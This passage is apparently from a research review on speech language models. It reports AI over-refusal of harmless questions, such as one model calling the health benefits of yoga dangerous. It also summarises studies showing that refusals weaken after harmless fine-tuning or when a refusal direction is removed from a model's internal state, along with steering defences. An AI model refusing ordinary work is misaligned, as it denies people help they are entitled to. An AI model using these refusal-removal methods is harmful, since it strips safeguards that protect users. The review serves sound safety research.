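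Their paper concerns written language, but the case for imitation also applies to speech. Listeners interpret an "um" or a rising pitch without instruction, and these cues take less time than a spoken caveat. Kirkland's listening test suggests that developers could use fillers for large changes in perceived doubt, and pitch and pace for smaller ones.

A machine's hesitation need not mean anything. Goupil and colleagues suggest that these cues work in people because mental effort affects the voice. A text-to-speech program can produce the same sounds without that effort, and developers may add them simply to make a voice seem natural, as with the "ähm" in the symptom checker. People also hedge to be polite, particularly to someone of higher status, so a model that copied human habits too closely would sound unsure of answers it had good reason to give plainly.

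Milford and colleagues, cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, argue that medical AI should be clearly non-human, because human-like designs draw on people's trust in other humans and blur the distinction between a machine and a doctor.

Imitated hesitation is informative only if the answers that follow it are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant says "um" before 20 of 100 answers. If half of those 20 are wrong and only a tenth of the others are, the "um" is a useful warning. If the error rates are the same, it misleads people about which answers to check. The speech synthesizer would therefore need to receive the model's internal confidence along with the text.

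A human-sounding cue can easily mislead listeners about a synthetic voice. *Pardon my disfluency* (Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, 2023) tested synthetic lectures on two groups of 16 listeners, who rated the speaker's competence out of 7. The first group's ratings averaged 5.69 when the speech was fluent and 3.38 when it contained eight unusual repetitions. The second group heard the same recordings with a short apology for being anxious, and their ratings averaged 5.13 and 4.81. The gap between fluent and disfluent speech was therefore 2.31 points without the apology and 0.32 with it, even though the synthetic voice had no anxiety to apologise for.

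## What speech training does to behaviour learned in text

Testing a finished model can show that it behaves differently in speech than in text, but seldom shows why. Training experiments give better evidence of the cause, because researchers can change one training step and compare the results. Most of these experiments measure accuracy and some measure refusal, but the ones that measure calibration use text models.

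### The text model and its first training on speech

Developers usually start from a post-trained text model. They align speech with text, often by having the model transcribe recordings. They then use spoken instruction tuning to teach the model to answer spoken requests. Some add preference training, which rewards the answers that listeners or a judge model prefer.

Post-training can damage calibration before any speech is involved. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Huang and colleagues compare six text models before and after instruction tuning. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

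Instruction tuning can harm calibration even on inputs that the tuning data didn't include. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that models became overconfident in languages absent from the tuning data, without becoming more accurate in them. The text model's post-training also left out speech, so calibration on speech might suffer similarly, but this is only an analogy. The paper's remedy, label smoothing, trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty.

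Speech alignment carries a different risk, because transcription training may overwrite the text model's earlier habits unless developers freeze the model. In this training, the correct response to a harmful request or an unanswerable question is to transcribe it, so the model is never rewarded for refusing or expressing doubt.

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, tracked this process in a Llama model. They trained it to transcribe speech, then to produce speech, then to answer spoken questions, and gave it typed tests after each stage. Over the three stages, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 14.3% on one set of factual questions and from 67.1% to 9.2% on a test of following written instructions. The largest losses came when the model learned to produce speech.

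*Speech-IFEval* (2025) reports smaller but still large losses in two early speech language models, LTU-AS and SALMONN, which followed instructions about half as well as their text counterparts, even when the test discounted errors in hearing. Their developers had tried to prevent this by training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. Companies often put rules about refusing and hedging in written instructions, so a model that follows instructions less reliably could also break those rules.

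### Forgetting and unequal treatment of spoken input

The 2025 distillation study by Wang and colleagues separates two kinds of loss in finished models. Each table cell gives scores out of 100 for T1 (original model, typed), T2 (speech-trained model, typed) and T3 (speech-trained model, spoken).

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Factual questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 96.5 → 98.5 → 11.4 | 76.6 → 57.9 → 39.7 | 76.7 → 51.0 → 14.9 |
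| Mini-Omni2 | 95.4 → 92.9 → 57.5 | 22.3 → 11.4 → 9.3 | 21.8 → 14.0 → 11.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 99.8 → 96.7 → 96.7 | 58.2 → 51.2 → 35.7 | 35.9 → 33.4 → 26.3 |
| MiniCPM | 98.9 → 98.8 → 97.7 | 68.5 → 63.1 → 50.7 | 71.2 → 47.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9 → 99.8 → 99.8 | 68.5 → 61.4 → 58.2 | 71.2 → 59.7 → 53.3 |
| Freeze-Omni | 98.3 → not run → 97.3 | 64.9 → not run → 53.5 | 56.4 → not run → 23.4 |

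The speech-trained models lost factual knowledge but largely kept their ability to refuse. Between T1 and T2, their scores on factual questions fell by 5 to 19 points, while their refusal scores never fell by more than about 3 points.

When refusal collapsed, it did so only for spoken requests. LLaMA-Omni refused nearly every typed request but only about one in nine spoken ones. Some of the answers it gave instead of refusing may have been confused, since it scored close to chance on two spoken four-option multiple-choice tests. But confusion can't fully explain the drop, because Peng and colleagues found that the model gave harmful answers far more often to spoken requests than to typed ones.

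Freeze-Omni lost 33 points in instruction following, though its refusals hardly changed. Its text model is kept frozen, so the loss must come from how it handles spoken input.

The relative size of the two losses varies by model. Averaged over all the tests, LLaMA-Omni lost 7 points to forgetting and 37 to spoken input, while MiniCPM lost 8 to forgetting and 4 to spoken input. However, the "forgetting" figure includes the effects of everything developers did between the text model and the released speech model, which may include new safety training. Qwen2.5-Omni's slightly higher refusal score suggests that some of these changes were improvements.

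Wang and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their figures can't show whether speech training affects a model's doubt as little as its refusals, which mostly survived in typed use, or as much as its factual knowledge, which didn't.

### Harmless recordings that weaken refusal

Once a speech model is public, other developers may train it further. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested whether training on harmless recordings could weaken refusal. Their main training set had 6,083 factual questions spoken in 11 English accents. A typical question is when the polio vaccine was developed, with the answer "1955".

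The researchers froze each model's speech encoder and used LoRA to train the text model behind it. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

To compare training on audio with training on text, the researchers took the quarter of the questions whose wording was closest in meaning to harmful requests. They trained one copy of each model on the recordings and another on the transcripts, for the same number of steps. The table shows the share of spoken harmful requests that each model then answered harmfully.

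| Model | Before training | After training on recordings | After training on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

For Audio Flamingo 3, training on the recordings increased unsafe compliance, while training on the transcripts reduced it. For Qwen2.5-Omni, both increased it, but the transcripts increased it more. The transcripts also had the worse effect on average when the researchers used half or three quarters of the questions. The public software for a third model, Kimi-Audio, doesn't support training on text alone. Training it on the same quarter of the recordings raised its unsafe compliance rate from 4.62% to 87.12%.

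The models' refusals weakened without a general breakdown. In a check on one badly affected copy of each model, accuracy on a reasoning test changed by between −5.3 and +0.7 points. But every harmful request in the safety tests was spoken, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals of typed requests weakened too.

### How far the audio encoder explains the results

Roh and colleagues attribute the opposite results to differences in how each model passes sound to its text model. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's adapter compresses speech into a region of the text model's input space far from written text. The model learned refusal from written text, so its refusals of spoken requests are fragile, and training on recordings changes its behaviour in that region. Training on transcripts changes its behaviour elsewhere and doesn't affect those refusals.

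They describe Qwen2.5-Omni as passing the encoder's output on with little change. This keeps speech and text close together, so training on either can disturb the same refusals. They argue that training on text does more damage because text enters where the model originally learned to refuse.

This account explains why transcripts might leave Audio Flamingo 3's spoken refusals intact, but not why they improved them. It also uses the same fact, that text enters where the model learned to refuse, as a reason why refusal would be protected in one model and vulnerable in the other.

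Roh and colleagues argue that Audio Flamingo 3's adapter discards details of how a clip sounds, but the results of training on other recordings fit this explanation less well. If it were right, choosing clips that sounded similar to the harmful requests should have had about the same effect as choosing clips at random. Random clips raised the harmful answer rate to between 13.9% and 24.6%, while similar-sounding clips lowered it to between 2.9% and 3.7%.

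The effect also depended on the questions. Training on a set of multiple-choice questions left Audio Flamingo 3's rate at about 7%, even though its encoder and adapter were the same as before, but raised Kimi-Audio's to as much as 71.2%. Emotion-recognition recordings with written reasoning barely affected the two models trained on them. The form of the answers could matter as much as the sound, since the multiple-choice answers are single letters, while the emotion examples encourage the model to reason first.

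Some of the variation may be chance. Audio Flamingo 3's rate was 32.1% after training on the three quarters of the factual questions closest in meaning to harmful requests, and 2.3% after training on the three quarters farthest from them. Those two selections must share at least two thirds of their questions, so either the questions that differ have a very large effect or results vary a lot between training runs. The published tables give one figure per condition, without a range from repeated runs.

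Results from adding noise to Kimi-Audio's training recordings suggest the same conclusion. The model's rate was 0.96% with café noise and 18.46% with traffic noise, instead of 87.12%. The researchers call this test exploratory.

The experiment is good evidence that training on harmless audio can weaken refusal, since it did so in all three models. It is much weaker evidence about the encoder's role, because only two models had the text comparison, those two differ in many ways besides their adapters, and all three use encoders from the Whisper family. A better test would give one text model two different adapters and repeat the same training several times.

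### Do short spoken answers remove hedges?

Preference training could weaken hedging in another way. People like spoken answers to be short, and caveats make them longer. The hypothesis is that training on short, fluent spoken answers teaches a model to leave caveats out.

Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024, *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*) had people either read or listen to GPT-4's answers to 80 questions. Listeners rated the length of the answers lower than readers did (1.44 versus 1.70 out of 2), mainly because the answers seemed too long when spoken. Both groups rated correctness nearly the same. The researchers then asked listeners which answer they preferred in each of 20,000 spoken pairs, and used the choices to train two text models.

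Listeners usually can't check a fact while hearing it, so they could easily prefer a confident answer to an equally good one with a caveat. Cho and colleagues measured length, readability and symbols that can't be read aloud, but not hedges.

Preference training doesn't always shorten answers much either. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a speech language model to prefer answers suited to listening. The training combined an objective that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one with another that has the model imitate the preferred answer.

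| Version of the model | Average words per answer |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 326 |
| After preference training | 302 |
| Before training, with an instruction to speak naturally | 66 |
| After training, with the instruction | 78 |

The written instruction accounted for nearly all the shortening, and the trained model gave slightly longer answers when given that instruction. If brevity removes hedges, a voice product's standing instructions may remove more of them than its training does.

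The scoring guide for Zhao and colleagues' final test gives the lowest mark to factual errors, the next lowest to partial errors and needless refusals, and the highest to accurate answers in short, conversational sentences. It does not reward admitting doubt. Training a model towards such a guide would discourage it from inventing facts, but would not encourage it to distinguish reliable answers from uncertain ones.

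The nearest test of brevity comes from text. *Phare* (2025) found that most models spread more misinformation when told to be concise. Judge models tend to favour long answers, so the researchers reviewed 50 judgments of answers given under that instruction and 50 of answers given without it. They found three errors in each group, which suggests that judge bias didn't cause the increase. But the increase doesn't show that the models dropped hedges. They could also have left false premises uncorrected because a correction takes too many words.

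Short answers can still express doubt, since "probably Tuesday" is only one word longer than "Tuesday". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train this in text. The researchers sample several answers to a question, estimate the model's confidence from how well the answers agree, and express that confidence in a phrase. They then add the phrase to the answer, at the end or within the sentence, and train the model on the result.

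Preference data could also reward honesty directly. *SageLM* (2025) is a judge model that scores spoken answers for truthfulness and honesty, as well as helpfulness, instruction following and vocal style. Using it to train an assistant might help preserve the assistant's hedges, if its honesty criterion includes expressing appropriate doubt.

No published experiment appears to test the full hypothesis in speech. Such a test would train two copies of one speech language model on the same spoken questions with equally short answers, but only one copy's training answers would hedge where the model was unsure. Comparing stated confidence with accuracy before and after training would show whether brevity or the lack of hedged examples makes calibration worse.

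### Learning from the text model's answers

A repair that works suggests what had gone wrong. One repair is distillation, which uses the original text model as a teacher. The teacher receives a question as text, the speech-trained student receives the same question as audio, and training makes the student's answer more like the teacher's.

Wang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Omni, with about 45,000 spoken questions and 22,000 typed ones. The loss, which training tries to reduce, has two parts:

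loss = cross-entropy + λ × τ² × KL(p ‖ q)

Cross-entropy is high when the student gives low probability to the words of a target answer. The second part compares the teacher's probabilities for the next word, p, with the student's, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(word) × log (p(word) ÷ q(word))

Suppose the teacher gives "Tuesday" a probability of 60% and "Wednesday" 40%, while the student gives them 90% and 10%. The KL term is then about 0.31 (using natural logarithms), and it falls to 0 when the student matches the teacher. The KL term therefore helps preserve the teacher's uncertainty, whereas cross-entropy on a target answer, which contains only one of the two days, pushes the student towards 100% for that day.

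The researchers set the temperature τ to 2, which flattens both sets of probabilities so that less likely words have more influence. Flattening also weakens the training signal, and multiplying by τ² compensates for that. They set the weight λ to 0.5.

The choice of target answers mattered most. The table shows Qwen2.5-Omni's scores with spoken questions.

| Training | All tests | Factual questions | Refusal |
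|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 58.2 | 99.8 |
| Answers from the dataset | 71.3 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| Answers from the dataset, with KL | 74.4 | 56.9 | 99.8 |
| Answers from the text model | 75.7 | 59.3 | 99.2 |
| Answers from the text model, with KL | 75.8 | 59.5 | 99.4 |
| Answers from the text model, plus typed questions | 77.2 | 60.9 | 99.2 |

The second and fourth rows use the same kind of spoken questions but different answers, and only the dataset's answers made the model worse. Some of the forgetting therefore seems to come from imitating unfamiliar answers rather than from sound. Adding typed questions helped further, but the best version still scored more than five points below the original text model's 82.8.

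Refusal was nearly perfect before the repair, so the experiment can't show whether distillation would restore lost refusals. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure calibration, although the KL term gives clearer reason to expect an effect on it from this repair than from the others. The best-scoring version omitted that term. Even if the speech model matched the text model perfectly, it would copy the text model's overconfidence as well as its uncertainty.

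Cui and colleagues combined distillation with an input much closer to text: a transcript and a short numerical summary of how the person spoke. Their model had the smallest gap among those they compared, although its language model was trained on only about 1,000 hours of audio. This supports the view that part of the loss comes from the form in which speech reaches the text model. Transcription errors would still affect the model's answers, as they do in a cascade. They measured the gap by question-answering accuracy, so the result doesn't cover calibration or refusal.

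### Learning from the model's own answers

A weakness of distillation on fixed answers is that the student learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, including ones that start badly.

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, instead had Qwen3-Omni write four answers of its own to each question. The text model then scored every word or word piece of those answers, having read the question that the speech model heard:

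feedback = log p(word | typed question, text model) − log p(word | spoken question, speech model)

Suppose the speech model begins an answer with "Certainly" 50% of the time, while the text model would do so 10% of the time. The feedback is log(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about −1.6, so training makes that opening less likely. In principle, the same feedback could restore a refusal or a hedge that the speech model had dropped. The method also gives similar feedback on typed questions.

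Before this training, Qwen3-Omni scored 11.3% below its text model on spoken tests and 5.5% below it on typed ones, averaged over three benchmarks. The training narrowed these gaps to 3.4% and 1.0%. Two other methods widened the spoken gap, to 22.8% with ordinary training on dataset answers and to 19.6% with training on the text model's written answers.

That last result conflicts with the gains Wang and colleagues got from a text model's answers. The two experiments used different models, questions and training settings, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Together, the results suggest that good target answers sometimes help but don't reliably prevent damage.

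Cao and colleagues also trained a version on typed questions only, and its spoken gap fell from 11.3% to 6.9%. Because this training included no speech, about two fifths of the original spoken gap probably came from abilities that had weakened in text too. Training only on spoken questions narrowed the gap to 5.1% and also improved typed performance.

The effect on safety is hard to judge from these results. One benchmark includes harmful requests, but the published score averages them with six other kinds of task, and that average barely changed (from 89.2 to 89.3). Cao and colleagues mention MiniLLM, an earlier text method that used a related objective partly to improve calibration, but they did not test calibration.

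### Mixing text back in

Replay is a simpler repair, in which the developer mixes some examples from earlier stages into each new stage of training. Hsiao and colleagues added a sample from each earlier dataset equal to 0.5% of the new stage's data. These samples included typed instructions with answers from a similar text model. The table shows accuracy on the factual questions described earlier.

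| Training | Typed question, written answer | Spoken question, written answer | Spoken question, spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 70.0% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Speech training | 14.3% | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Speech training with replay | 66.3% | 50.3% | 28.7% |

Including a few text examples in the later training stages prevented almost all the loss of accuracy on typed input, which is strong evidence that the model forgot because those stages left text out. Averaging the model's weights from different stages worked much less well. The highest accuracy it achieved on typed input was 19.3%.

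Even with replay, the model still scored 16 points lower on spoken questions than on typed ones, and another 22 points lower when it had to speak its answer. Its score for following typed instructions recovered only partly, reaching 47.5% compared with 67.1% originally.

Hsiao and colleagues did not test refusal or calibration. Replay may protect only the behaviour that appears in the replayed examples. A developer who wants to keep refusals and hedges would need to include both in those examples, and check that the model still uses them when the question is spoken.

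### Safety training without needless refusals

Developers can also retrain refusal after adding speech. Yang, Qu and colleagues did this with three generations of Qwen audio models in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025). They built 700 pairs of similar questions, such as how to teach a dog to kill cats and how to teach it to befriend them. A model trained on such pairs can't succeed by refusing everything that mentions dogs and cats.

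The researchers compared several ways of training. The simplest trained the model on complete safe answers to 1,400 questions from an existing dataset. Others trained it only on the first word of the answer, which for a refusal is usually "I", as in "I'm sorry". The researchers' own method changed the model's internal state just before that first word, moving it towards refusal for harmful questions and away from refusal for harmless ones. It also penalised large changes to the model's weights.

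The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni as percentages.

| Training | Harmful answers, typed | Harmful answers, speech only | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Complete safe answers | 24.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| First word, unrelated harmless questions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| First word, paired questions | 2.6 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Internal state, paired questions | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

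Training on complete safe answers made the model less safe, which Yang and colleagues blame on a lack of safety data suited to audio models. Like Roh and colleagues' experiment with harmless recordings, this result shows that training on well-intended, harmless-looking data may not preserve a model's refusals.

The other methods reduced harmful answers, but two of them also made the model refuse more harmless questions. The paper's own method largely avoided this, with needless refusals rising by an average of 0.88 points across the three models. Helpfulness ratings in spoken conversation stayed about the same for the two newer models but fell from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10 for the oldest.

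The training examples paired a spoken question with a written line, yet safety also improved for typed questions and for speech alone. A small amount of safety training can therefore transfer between kinds of input, at least for plain harmful questions in one family of models.

Developers may not always need to retrain a model. Roh and colleagues took one badly affected copy of each model and added a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers to the 520 requests fell from 24–66%, depending on the model, to below 1%, so the models could still refuse. But the researchers didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests, and such refusals rose sharply under a similar instruction in Feng and colleagues' tests.

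Neither safety experiment measured calibration, and the repair by Yang and colleagues might affect it. Their method makes the model less likely to start its answers to harmless questions with "I". Hedges such as "I think", "I'm not sure" and "I don't know" also start with "I" in English, so the training could reduce useful hedges along with needless refusals. On a test that counts only refusals and harmful answers, the model would still score better.

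## Measurements inside the model

Training experiments can show that speech training weakened a behaviour, but not whether typed and spoken requests trigger the same process inside the model. When a model's weights are public, researchers can record its internal activity and alter that activity to see what changes. They have done this mainly to explain lost accuracy and to find where refusal happens, so the results are only indirect evidence about calibration.

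### Direction and length

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (Qwen2.5-Omni has 28). Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an internal representation, for every word or slice of sound. In Qwen2-Audio, each list has 4,096 numbers. To compare a typed sentence with its spoken version, researchers can average the lists for each version and treat each average as an arrow with a direction and a length.

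Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and the typed sentence gave (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. The table compares it with two possible spoken versions.

| Spoken version | Length | Cosine similarity to the typed version | Distance from the typed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 1.4 |

Cosine similarity compares only direction. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles:

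cosine similarity = (x · y) ÷ (length of x × length of y)

Here x · y means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Distance is the gap between the tips of the arrows. The typed sentence matches (6, 8) better in direction and (4, 3) better in distance.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, applied both measures to eight speech language models that they had trained. They connected a Whisper speech encoder to each of four text models from the Llama and Qwen families, then trained each combination twice, once with LoRA and once by updating all of the text model's weights. The training data contained about 637,000 requests in synthetic speech. On average, scores fell by 25% between the original text model with typed questions (T1) and the trained model with spoken ones (T3). Training accounted for a drop of 8.79% and the switch to spoken input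 for a drop of 16.46%.

In deeper layers, the vectors for the typed and spoken versions pointed in increasingly similar directions, but the distance between them grew. Xiang and colleagues interpret the growing distance as a growing difference in size, but distance can also grow because both vectors get longer. For example, (30, 40) and (40, 30) have the same cosine similarity as (3, 4) and (4, 3) but are ten times as far apart.

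Models with more similar directions had smaller modality gaps. Average cosine similarity accounted for 75% of the variation in the gap among the LoRA versions and 39% among the fully trained versions. However, the researchers measured each model at several stages of training. Similarity rose and the gap shrank as training went on, so the two could be correlated even if neither affects the other.

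Refusal recovered faster than factual accuracy over the same stages. After 2,000 training steps, the LoRA version of the smallest model scored 88.1% for refusing typed harmful requests but only 32.2% for spoken ones. After 10,000 steps, the spoken score was 84.4% and the typed score was unchanged. Over the same period, the gap on factual questions narrowed only from 16.6 to 9.8 points. Xiang and colleagues had filtered the training data for safety, so the model probably learned little about refusing from the recordings.

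### Changing the spoken version

The researchers edited the representations of spoken factual questions to test whether a representation's direction or length affects the answer. For each word of the typed question, they found the most similar slice of sound. These slices came in roughly the same order as the words, although nobody had trained the models to line them up. In the three slices that matched their words least well, the researchers replaced either the direction or the length with that of the typed version. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

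| Text model and training | Typed | Spoken | Spoken, direction matched | Spoken, length matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 43.58 | 33.45 | 38.52 | 37.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.92 | 38.88 | 40.51 | 38.16 |
| Llama3.1-8B, all weights | 41.05 | 36.53 | 32.91 | 31.65 |
| Llama3.1-8B, LoRA | 53.16 | 45.75 | 49.19 | 42.86 |

Matching the direction helped three of the four models, while matching the length helped only one. Matching the length of every slice made all four models worse. The models may therefore rely on the difference in length when they process speech.

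Some of the corrected answers had been wrong because the model misheard the question, for example hearing "Brittany" as "Britain". In others, the model had understood the question but got the fact wrong. The edit needs the typed version of the question, so it can help diagnose errors but is not a fix for a voice assistant.

### Close representations, different answers

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) also found that speech becomes text-like inside a model. When the researchers decoded the internal state at each layer, it favoured speech tokens in the first few layers, text tokens through most of the middle, and speech tokens again at the end. If a model handles speech much like text in its middle layers, behaviour it learned from text could take effect there.

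*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* examines whether this is enough for the model to give the same answer, comparing four open models on typed and spoken versions of the same questions. It measures closeness with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether parts of a question that resemble each other in the typed version also do so in the spoken one. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when the questions were spoken, on tests of general knowledge (SpeechMMLU) and reasoning (BBH).

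| Model | Loss on SpeechMMLU | Loss on BBH | Typed and spoken versions close in the middle layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.25 | 12.8 | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.02 | 7.7 | Yes |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 58.8 | about 12.1 | Broadly, with less match between particular layers |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.07 | 2.2 | No |

Qwen2.5-Omni lost almost 13 points on reasoning even though its representations of typed and spoken input were close, while Qwen2-Audio, whose representations were not close, lost only about two points on the same test. A developer who measured only the representations would have predicted that Qwen2-Audio would lose more.

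The researchers calculated a margin at each layer, the probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor, to find where the answers diverge. In a run of 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni got 233 right only when they were typed and 107 right only when they were spoken. Over the last six layers, the margin was larger in text by an average of 0.135 for the first group and larger in speech by 0.230 for the second. Some difference near the end was inevitable because the researchers grouped the questions by outcome, but it is informative that the difference appeared after the middle layers, where the two versions had been close.

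The researchers also looked at attention, which a model uses to draw on different parts of its input. In the late layers, Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention over about 3.7 times as many positions in speech as in text. When the researchers concentrated the attention on fewer slices of sound, the model favoured one of two answers more strongly, whether or not that answer was correct. A fix that made a model more decisive but no more accurate would worsen overconfidence.

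Changing the recording gave mixed results too. Playing the speech 20% faster corrected 113 of the 233 answers that had been wrong only in speech, but overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, so the change must also have made about 90 correct answers wrong.

### The refusal direction

Similar representations don't show which part of the internal activity makes a model refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, developed a way to find out in text models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and averaged its internal state for each group. The difference between the averages is a candidate refusal direction:

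r = average state for harmful prompts − average state for harmless prompts

They computed such a direction at several layers and positions and kept the one that worked best. To test whether the model uses it, they removed it from the model's state x. With r̂ as r scaled to a length of 1:

x after removal = x − (x · r̂) r̂

If r̂ is (1, 0) and the state is (3, 4), removal leaves (0, 4). Everything except the refusal component stays the same.

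In 13 chat models, removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding r to the state made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed only the internal state and the behaviour changed with it.

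### The same direction in speech

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) applied this method to five audio models. They used 588 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject, all in synthetic speech. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. In the main test, they computed the direction from some categories of harm and removed it when testing requests from four other categories.

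Their main measure is the refusal margin, which compares the probability that an answer starts with a word typical of refusals, such as "I" or "Sorry", with the probability that it starts with a word such as "Sure":

refusal margin = log (probability of refusal openers ÷ probability of compliance openers)

Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.85 on harmful requests, so refusal openers were about 940 times as likely as compliance openers. Removing the direction at layer 16, in the middle of the text model, lowered the margin by 7.10, to slightly below zero. Removing the corresponding direction at the adapter, where sound enters the text model, lowered it by only 0.013. Blanking the speech encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7, so the sound still mattered, but none of the directions Foo and Lee tested at the adapter controlled refusal.

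They then computed the direction from typed prompts and removed it while the model processed speech. This had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. In the opposite test, on typed prompts, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the typed one. Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of typed and spoken prompts therefore depend on much of the same internal mechanism. This is the most direct evidence in this field that text and speech share a mechanism for any behaviour.

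This experiment compares typed and spoken input to the same speech-trained model (T2 against T3). It doesn't show that the original text model (T1) already had the direction, though that seems likely. DeSTA2.5, another of the five, has a frozen text model, and removing a direction there lowered its margin by 6.03.

The size of the effect depends on the choice of harmless prompts. Foo and Lee first generated the harmless prompts from templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary instructions, so the direction may partly capture that difference in form. When they used more natural harmless prompts, removing the direction lowered the margin by only 1.79, still far more than the 0.03 they measured at layer 8.

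### What a direction can and cannot show

A classifier trained on a model's internal activity, usually called a probe, can show that information is present, but only an intervention can show whether the model's behaviour depends on it. At layer 8, for example, Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.997), but removing the direction there barely affected the refusal margin.

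An intervention that changes the margin may not change the answer. The table shows what happened to the models' refusals when Foo and Lee removed the direction at the listed layer.

| Model | Harmful spoken requests refused before removal | Layer | Change in refusal margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 16 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 18 | −5.56 | 49% |
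| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 20 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 20 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 20 | −6.03 | 0% |

The margin fell by a similar amount in Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA2.5, but three quarters of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals became harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's did. In models that started with a higher margin, it may have been able to fall further before they complied. The margin also covers only the first word, and a model that begins with "Sure" can still decline later in the sentence. Foo and Lee had to exclude LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost nothing, so the method provides little information about models that already rarely refuse spoken requests.

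### Steering a model towards refusal

Adding a direction, which is called steering, can also defend a model without retraining it. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first tried two methods from text models on Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. One used the difference between harmless and harmful spoken questions, and the other used the difference between harmful spoken questions the model refused and those it answered. Both methods made the models less safe.

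The paper's own method takes the steering direction from written text. It gives the model harmful spoken questions with and without the written sentence "I cannot assist with that", and averages the difference in the model's internal state. It then removes the parts of this difference that also vary strongly among harmless questions, so that steering interferes less with ordinary answers. While the model writes its answer, the method adds a small amount of what remains to the internal state.

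To measure needless refusals, Lin and colleagues paired each harmful question with a similar harmless one, such as how to fake a bank statement and how to obtain an official one. They combined the refusal rates into one score:

balanced refusal rate = ½ × (share of harmful questions refused + share of harmless questions not refused)

The table gives percentages for one set of spoken questions. AdaShield and FSD are written safety instructions.

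| Defence | Qwen2-Audio, harmful answers | Qwen2-Audio, balanced refusal | Kimi-Audio, harmful answers | Kimi-Audio, balanced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 70.2 | 15.6 | 61.4 |
| Harmless minus harmful speech | 84.0 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| Refused minus answered speech | 90.8 | 54.2 | 30.7 | 79.7 |
| AdaShield | 30.0 | 69.8 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| FSD | 12.0 | 63.2 | 19.6 | 61.2 |
| SARSteer | 10.8 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 88.8 |

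SARSteer cut harmful answers without increasing needless refusals as much as the written instructions did. One of those instructions, FSD, raised Qwen2-Audio's needless refusals from 21.6% to 63.6%. But SARSteer's own rate can't be worked out from the balanced score, since a score of 80% for Qwen2-Audio is possible with any rate from 0% to about 40%. Without the removal step, SARSteer was about as safe but had a lower balanced score, so that step probably reduces needless refusals. SARSteer hardly changed general ability.

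Lin and colleagues conclude that the internal activity produced by speech is unsuitable for steering. The failure of their first method is weak evidence for this, because the method subtracts in the opposite order from Arditi and colleagues. Adding "harmless minus harmful" shifts the model towards treating a harmful request as harmless, which should suppress refusal. The failure of the second method is better evidence, because its vector points from answering towards refusing.

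Foo and Lee's results also show that the conclusion is too broad. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the speech-derived direction to harmless spoken requests raised the refusal margin by 7.24. The findings may conflict because typed and spoken representations are close in Qwen2.5-Omni but not in Qwen2-Audio.

### Is there a shared signal of uncertainty?

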